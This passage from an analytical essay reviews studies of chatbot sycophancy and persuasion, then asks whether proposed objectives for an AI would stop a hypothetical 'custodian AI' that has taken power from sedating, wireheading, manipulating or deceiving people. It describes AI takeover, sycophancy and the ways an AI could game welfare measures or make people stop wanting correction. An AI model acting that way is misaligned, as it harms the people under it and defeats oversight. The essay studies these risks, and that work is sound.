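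In another experiment, 500 people tried all three chatbots without knowing which was which, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They said it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than the other participants to say it gave the most useful advice. Letting people choose would therefore not remove the problem.

### Evidence that AI can help

The sycophantic chatbot made people feel better right after talking to it, but over the three weeks their emotional well-being was no different from that of people who used the neutral or challenging versions. Ibrahim and colleagues note that some other studies of similar length had similar results. These studies compare kinds of chatbot, so they provide little evidence about whether using one at all does people good. Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026), in *Optimising for Flourishing*, note that relatively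 little research estimates the effect of chatbots on mental health or flourishing.

At least one trial found a clear benefit. In 2025, Michael Heinz, Nicholas Jacobson and colleagues at Dartmouth College reported on 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. Symptoms improved more in those who used a chatbot called Therabot for four weeks than in those on a waiting list. A waiting list is a weak comparison, since expecting help can itself make people feel better. Therabot learned from therapy conversations prepared by experts rather than from users' ratings, so the result fits the view that the problem lies in what training rewards rather than in seeking comfort from a machine.

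AI can also correct people's beliefs. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues had language models argue for or against conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about them. The models could increase or decrease belief in the theories, and a later correction could reverse the increase. But people the AI had argued towards a conspiracy theory found it more informative, and trusted AI more, than those it had argued out of one. Training on their approval would therefore have rewarded arguing for conspiracy theories. Instructing the models to give only accurate information made them much worse at promoting the theories.

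### Why covert persuasion has had little effect

The best direct test suggests that current chatbots can do little to change people's beliefs covertly as they go about their lives. An AI that could do this would have an easy way to make people content. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one conversation in which it openly tried to persuade them. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 for the single open conversation.

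Even strong persuasive effects from AI fade. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI was more persuasive than skilled human persuaders. In the studies with a later follow-up, AI shifted attitudes by 12.9 points immediately after the conversation, and 1.9 points remained when the researchers contacted people again in September 2026. Tadepalli argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026) that the persuasive power found in such studies has not shown up in the real world.

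These results count against the idea that today's chatbots are already changing people's minds without their knowledge. They are less reassuring about sycophancy, because the covert chatbot argued against people's views, while a sycophantic one agrees with them and makes people surer of them. The evidence on sycophancy is mixed, though. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, a 2026 study, found that chatbots designed to be especially sycophantic did not make people's choices more polarised.

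### Sycophancy in the newest models

Sycophancy has continued since the GPT-4o episode. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight recent models in longer conversations, using 390 scenarios designed to elicit sycophancy and 110 in which the user deserved some support. With an ordinary prompt, the models failed between 26% (Grok 4.6) and 64% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) of the sycophancy scenarios, and five failed about half or more.

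Instructing the models to put accuracy first cut GPT-6 Astra's failure rate from 27.4% to 3.1% and Gemini 3.8 Flash's from 64.4% to 7.4%. But the same instruction made the models colder towards people who deserved support. In those scenarios, GPT-6 Astra's failure rate rose from 0.9% to 15.5% and Gemini 3.8 Flash's from 5.5% to 41.8%. Developers can evidently suppress most sycophancy in current models, but a blunt instruction replaces some of it with unwarranted coldness.

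Some models are much more sycophantic than others. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) compared ten models and found Claude Sonnet 4.6 the least sycophantic, with GLM 5.1, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Doubao Seed 1.8 among the worst. Many of the models flattered people more in personal conflicts than in conflicts at work. Anthropic reports that sycophancy has declined across generations of models, while *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* found no significant trend since 2024 across a wider range of models. Both could be right if only some developers have made progress.

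It is also uncertain whether training on approval is the main cause of sycophancy. Williams and colleagues noted in 2024 that nobody knew how much came from reinforcement training and how much from the text that models learn from beforehand. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measures sycophancy at different stages of training and disputes the usual explanation. If much of it comes from imitating people, who also flatter one another, its presence in today's models is weaker evidence about what pursuing approval does. Williams and colleagues' experiments avoid this problem because they compared the same model before and after training on ratings.

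### From pleasing people to controlling their minds

The evidence best supports the claim that pressure for approval can lead an AI to please people at their own expense, and that people will often thank it for this. It gives much less support to the prediction that an AI would try to control their minds. In the Claude conversations, people usually asked for the verdicts and scripts they got. Anthropic describes them as voluntarily giving up their judgement, and Claude as obliging them. An AI that merely obliged people would be unlikely to become a custodian AI, since few people would ask it to take over the world. A custodian AI would need aims and foresight that none of these studies found.

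The advice setting comes closest to an exception. There the model changed what users did and later received better ratings because of it. This is making someone easier to please on a small scale, but it took only two turns and depended on simulated users who enjoyed the harm. When Williams and colleagues tried training over as many as ten turns, training was too unstable to make the behaviour significantly worse. They expect better training methods to make such manipulation more effective, which is plausible but untested. It is also uncertain whether a model trained on approval would keep seeking it once it held power, because trained values carry over unevenly to new situations.

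Some of the reassuring results depend on conditions that a custodian AI would remove. Velez and colleagues think earlier experiments overstate the danger to democracy because a chatbot can't force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation. A custodian AI could force people into such a conversation, repeat it before the effect wore off, and keep them from hearing anyone who disagreed. Nobody could withdraw the AI the way OpenAI withdrew its update.

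## Kinds of concern that would rule out manufactured contentment

Nobody could remove a custodian AI, so people under its control would depend on what it cared about. Several writers have proposed richer targets for an AI than satisfaction or calm, mostly for AI systems that people still control. A proposal protects people only if sedation, wireheading, manipulation and illusion all score badly under it, even when the AI looks for the easiest way to comply.

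### Broader measures of flourishing

In *Human Flourishing*, the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele defines flourishing as a life that is good in every respect, including the person's community and surroundings. He usually assesses six domains: happiness, health, meaning, character, close relationships, and financial and material stability. People answer two questions on each, from 0 to 10. For example, they rate how well they understand their purpose in life and how often they worry about safety, food or housing.

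VanderWeele's definition of flourishing is stricter than his twelve questions. He denies that a contented mafia boss is truly flourishing, or that anyone can fully flourish in a corrupt community. But people rate themselves on all twelve questions, so the mafia boss can give himself full marks for character, and someone in a well-made illusion can sincerely answer ten to everything. VanderWeele calls the questions a crude assessment and accepts that no measure could capture flourishing completely.

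How an AI combines the domains also matters. The scores below are invented, except those for the free life, which are close to the American averages VanderWeele reports. The geometric mean is the sixth root of the product of the six scores, so it penalises a low score in any domain.

| Life | Happiness | Health | Meaning | Character | Relationships | Stability | Average | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
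| Free life | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Wireheading | 10 | 7 | 4 | 4 | 7 | 10 | 7.0 | 6.5 |
| Curated illusion | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9.0 | 9.0 |

An AI that maximises the average score across domains would choose wireheading over the free life, because bliss and freedom from worry make up for a lack of meaning. Using the geometric mean instead, or requiring a minimum score in each domain, reverses this ranking. Ruan and colleagues recommend such minimums when organisations decide whether to adopt an AI system. But the illusion still ranks above the free life under all of these rules.

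To catch the illusion, the AI would need evidence besides people's answers. Ruan and colleagues would add records of preventable deaths, volunteering and time spent with other people, among other things. An honest count of time spent with real people would expose an illusion full of invented friends. But an AI could still persuade people to lead healthy, sociable lives in which they never questioned its rule. It would also keep the records itself, as the nursing homes did. Ruan and colleagues want flourishing to become the main objective of AI systems as material goods become abundant, but they warn against letting a system maximise a single flourishing score on its own authority. Nobody would be able to overrule a custodian AI with such a score.

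Others want to train chatbots with flourishing in mind. VanderWeele and Teubner (2026), in *Flourishing Considerations for AI*, want chatbots to steer people towards the six domains and back to human company, and want developers to stop making most or all companion chatbots. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose an optional mode that developers train on delayed outcomes such as regret. Their example is a user who keeps asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. Each comforting answer may be harmless, but weeks of them can put off an honest look at the relationship. Training could favour whole conversations that leave people with less regret.

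This is an improvement on approval at the end of a conversation, but the easiest way to cheat is to keep people from finding out what they should regret. Anderson and colleagues also let users overrule the model or leave the mode, which protects people only while the AI complies with their choice.

### Satisfaction that is informed and autonomous

L. W. Sumner measures welfare by happiness, but counts only happiness that is informed and autonomous, according to Thomas Søbirk Petersen's *What is it for a Life to go Well (or Badly)?* (2008). The happiness must not rest on false beliefs about parts of life that clearly matter to the person, and it must not come from such things as coercion or indoctrination. The autonomy requirement explains why Sumner distrusts the satisfaction of a "hopeless beggar" whose preferences have adapted to poverty.

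Together, the requirements seem to exclude contentment based on illusion or manipulation. They also cast doubt on any contentment that sedatives or electrodes produce without the person's free and informed agreement. But they apply only to beings that can meet them. Sumner judges the welfare of animals and young children by whether their lives feel agreeable, since they can't make informed judgements about their own lives. An AI maximising his measure would therefore have a reason to damage adults' minds until they couldn't make such judgements either, and then supply the pleasure that would count as their welfare. To prevent this, the requirements would have to depend on the abilities people had before the AI interfered.

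Petersen objects to Sumner's theory with a case in which a stranger points a toy gun at your head, counts to ten and walks away. Your terror rests on the false belief that the gun is real, so on Sumner's theory it does not make you worse off. An AI that accepted the theory could therefore cheat in another way, by making sure that someone's misery rested on a lie so that it would not count. Applying the information requirement only to happiness would remove that incentive.

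A harder problem is who decides whether a deception mattered. Petersen discusses a businessman whose family only pretended to love him. If he learns the truth, he may conclude that his life went badly or that it was great anyway, and Sumner leaves this up to him. Petersen objects that it is unclear which of a person's later judgements should count. The businessman might be bitter the next day but accept it ten years later, and an AI could use whichever judgement suited it. *Authentic Happiness* (2010) argues that Sumner's conditions lead him to an extreme form of subjectivism. On that view, an illusion is fine for anyone who wouldn't mind it, so an AI would have a reason to raise people not to mind.

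### A veto for the person before the AI's influence

Sumner leaves the final judgement to someone whom the AI may already have changed. An alternative is to give a veto to the person as they were before the AI influenced them. The AI would drop a plan if it concluded that this earlier person would have refused it, had they known all of it, including how they would end up. One of the eight objectives that Carroll and colleagues compared scores everything by people's original wants, which tends to lock those wants in. A veto is less rigid because it only forbids certain plans and leaves people free to change in other ways.

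The veto works best against gradual change. Someone who would accept ten small changes one at a time could still refuse the whole series, and the AI would have to respect that refusal. Most people would presumably refuse electrodes, permanent sedation and an illusion they hadn't chosen. A few would accept the experience machine, and it seems right that under the veto they could have it.

The protection a veto gives depends on what happens to people who use it. Many people would accept light sedation if the alternative were hunger or solitude, and a custodian AI controls the alternative. The veto therefore needs a guarantee that people who refuse will still have a decent life. The AI would also be relying on its own prediction of how a past person would respond, and that person can't correct it.

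Even an honest AI would eventually run out of people to consult. Someone born under its rule has no earlier self free of its influence, and after about a century this would be true of nearly everyone. The AI could ask what people from before the takeover would have thought, but it would then be making decisions for living people based on the presumed views of dead ones.

### Extrapolated volition

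An AI could consult people's idealised selves instead of their past ones. In 2004, Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligence should follow humanity's coherent extrapolated volition, or what we would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". The philosopher Michael Prinzing explains in *Friendly superintelligent AI* that the AI works out what each person would want under these conditions and acts only where the results agree. It leaves options open where it can't predict what someone would choose. People's present selves guide the process, so they should be able to understand and approve of the result.

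This allows for moral progress and doesn't require programmers to settle what well-being is. The AI may not need an exact answer either. Bostrom observed that people would more plausibly want a future of rich and happy lives than one in which everyone sits on stools in a dark room, in pain. They would probably reject mass sedation just as clearly. It is less certain that they would reject wireheading, because better-informed people might become hedonists. If they did, the procedure would favor wireheading, and its defenders could not easily object to that result.

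Prinzing objects that idealising eight billion people would take enormous computation, and that nobody has seen an extrapolated volition, so an AI would have no examples to learn from. He also expects hermits, financiers, communists and neo-Nazis to agree on little beyond basic needs. This lack of agreement might benefit people under a custodian AI, because an AI that provided food and shelter and otherwise left them alone would be much better than one that sedated them.

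An AI with a stake in the answer could cheat by choosing how the reflection goes. What someone would want after long thought may depend on which arguments they meet first. If one in a thousand random orderings of those arguments would lead a person to welcome the illusion, an AI that tries ten thousand will almost certainly find one, and can present the result as what that person really wants. Yudkowsky's condition that people's wishes should also govern how the AI extrapolates them is meant to help, but the AI would have to interpret those wishes too.

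### Equal love for everyone

Prinzing would rather instruct the AI to love humanity. He wants it to love every person equally, in the way that close friends and relatives do and with compassion for those in need. He excludes romantic love and attachment to particular individuals. In the psychological studies he cites, people consistently treat trust, caring, honesty, friendship and respect as central to love. They also find it contradictory to say that someone loves a person but isn't invested in that person's well-being for its own sake.

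Honesty counts against giving people illusions, and respect counts against manipulating them. Prinzing adds that loving someone is not a way of maximising anything. His example is that someone who killed a healthy person and used the organs to save five others could not plausibly claim to have loved the victim. An AI that loved people in this sense would not search for the highest-scoring way to love them, so the argument from edge instantiation would not apply. It could also learn from the many existing loving relationships.

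Love's weak point is that it can override what people want. Prinzing says that someone who loves you won't buy you the house by the sea that you want if they think it would be bad for you. He also considers a religious zealot who sincerely tries to help people by converting them by force. Prinzing replies that the zealot is mistaken about well-being and that a superintelligence would know better, since people mostly agree about which things are good for a person even when they disagree about why.

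That agreement is less helpful here than he suggests. In ordinary lives, pleasure, friendship and achievement often come together, so theories of well-being recommend much the same things. Manufactured contentment can provide pleasure without the other two, and then the theories disagree. An AI that loved everyone and believed in hedonism could give people electrodes that produce pleasure, believing this was good for them. Loving relatives also sometimes lie to people who are ill or confused, so an AI that learned from them might think it loving to give people a comforting illusion.

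Attachment to particular people might add some protection. A mother would not accept a more contented replacement for her daughter. Soares fears that an AI might swap people for altered versions that are easier to please, but an AI equally attached to every existing person in this way would have less reason to do so.

The table tests the five proposals against the four routes, assuming that the AI follows each one without using the cheats described above.

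| Concern | Sedation | Wireheading | Manipulation | Curated illusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flourishing, by self-ratings | Probably scores badly on meaning | Depends on how the domains combine | Can score well | Scores well |
| Flourishing, with honest outside records | Scores badly | Scores badly | Can score well | Scores badly if the friends are invented |
| Informed and autonomous satisfaction | Excluded unless freely chosen | Excluded unless freely chosen | Excluded | Excluded unless the truth would not matter to the person |
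| Earlier self's veto | Excluded for most people | Excluded for most people | Excluded for most people | Excluded for most people |
| Extrapolated volition | Probably excluded | Depends on what informed people would want | Probably excluded | Probably excluded |
| Equal love | Probably excluded | Depends on the AI's view of well-being | Excluded if love requires respect | Excluded if love requires honesty |

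### Less optimisation and more correction

Developers could also limit how hard an AI pursues its target. Yudkowsky argued in 2016 that a powerful AI needs at least one of three safeguards, unless someone finds another solution. Full coverage means its goals include everything people care about, so it can't push an omitted value to an extreme. Limited optimisation means it reliably produces only solutions people would consider ordinary. Low impact means it avoids large effects on anything people might consider important.

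Limited optimisation, also called mild optimisation, removes an AI's drive towards extremes but leaves its goal ambiguous. An AI that never looked for the best possible score might still take "keep residents calm" to mean sedating them, as some human carers did. As the cauldron example showed, the limit also has to apply to every part of the AI and every other AI it builds, and Yudkowsky did not know how to ensure that.

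A concern for low impact would count against plans that disrupt the world, but Yudkowsky notes that some strange solutions have only small effects. Sedating people, for example, uses few materials, leaves cities and rivers as they were, and makes them less likely to change anything. An AI that measured impact by physical change might favour sedation, so the measure also has to include changes in people's minds and in what they do with their lives.

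OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe a related rule that AI agents should prefer reversible actions, and minimise and disclose irreversible ones. This rule would count strongly against brain surgery, but less against a drug that wears off overnight. An AI could keep someone sedated for life through reversible actions by giving them a new dose each morning.

A great advantage of leaving people able to correct the AI is that nobody has to find the right target in advance. If people dislike the result, they can change it. But people in a convincing illusion see nothing to correct, and Heath's patient B-19 protested when the button was taken from him. An AI could accept every correction and still ensure that nobody wanted to make one. For correction to protect people, the AI would also have to leave their judgement alone or answer to others whom it had not treated. An AI that answered to outsiders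 like these would no longer hold effective power, so it would not be a custodian AI. Correction is therefore better at preventing manufactured contentment than at improving life under it.

### What developers tell their models

Developers already give their models written rules on some of these points. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, a public statement of how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) says that "Humanity should be in control of how AI is used" and promises not to allow its models to be used for manipulation or "undermining human autonomy". Under the Spec, a model should default to inaction if two of the highest-ranking rules conflict.

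That version also has a section called "Respect real-world ties", which OpenAI says discourages behaviour that could contribute to users' isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. When users show signs of delusion, the model should acknowledge their feelings without reinforcing false ideas. A month earlier, the company had added a section called "No other objectives". Its August 2026 update clarified how models should respond to false or unsupported premises and set out principles for their relationships with teenagers.

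In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to consider users' long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests. It wants Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted person who cares about us is, so that people return because they benefit and not because they feel compelled to. It accepts reliance on Claude that a person would endorse on reflection, a standard similar to extrapolated volition but more modest and applied to everyday life.

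Neither company tells its models to maximise anyone's well-being, which is sensible because most of the cheats above arise when an AI tries to get the highest possible score. However, OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that its released models did not yet fully reflect the Model Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presented tests to measure how closely the company's models follow it.

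### Concern that has to survive misalignment

Developers can choose what to write in a specification and how to train a model on it, but not which parts an AI will still care about after it has taken over against their wishes. As Laukkonen and colleagues note, a model may not learn the objective its developers specify. Each proposal therefore also has to protect people even in a damaged or weakened form.

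Some of these concerns would fail badly if an AI kept only part of them. An AI that kept the caring part of love but lost the honesty might build a comforting illusion for people. If the veto held by a person's earlier self were reduced to a requirement that nobody object now, sedating people would satisfy it.

A concern can also fail just by becoming weaker. In the earlier comparison of routes, an AI valued a year of high satisfaction at *V* and informed choice at *W*. If *V* is 1,000 and *W* is 300, a free life is worth 1,000 to it, an illusion 950 and sedation 945, so it leaves people free. If both values fall to a quarter while the costs stay the same, a free life is worth 175, an illusion 207.5 and sedation 232.5. The AI then sedates people, even though it values informed choice as highly relative to satisfaction as before.

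Manufactured contentment would not happen if giving people good lives took almost none of the AI's resources, as Greenblatt's estimates suggest it might. A strict requirement that any people the AI keeps must be free would also prevent it, but training might not leave that requirement intact.

The takeover is evidence about which concerns for people survived in the AI. An AI that honoured people's vetoes, accepted correction or treated them with respect would probably not have seized power over them. One that cared only about their health, pleasure or freedom from distress might well have done so, since it could expect to improve all three once in charge. The concerns that would best rule out manufactured contentment are therefore among those a custodian AI is least likely to have.

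That inference is not conclusive. A person who breaks a promise to gain a fortune may still keep promises that require little sacrifice. Similarly, an AI with a slight concern for consent might take control of the stars without people's consent, then respect their consent on Earth. Christiano's hope that even slight care would lead an AI to ask people what they want depends on an AI behaving in roughly this way. Developers might make this more likely by training models to respect consent in many different situations, since Anthropic's experiments found that some kinds of training carry over to unfamiliar cases much better than others. Nobody has tested whether an AI that had taken power without people's consent would respect their consent afterward.
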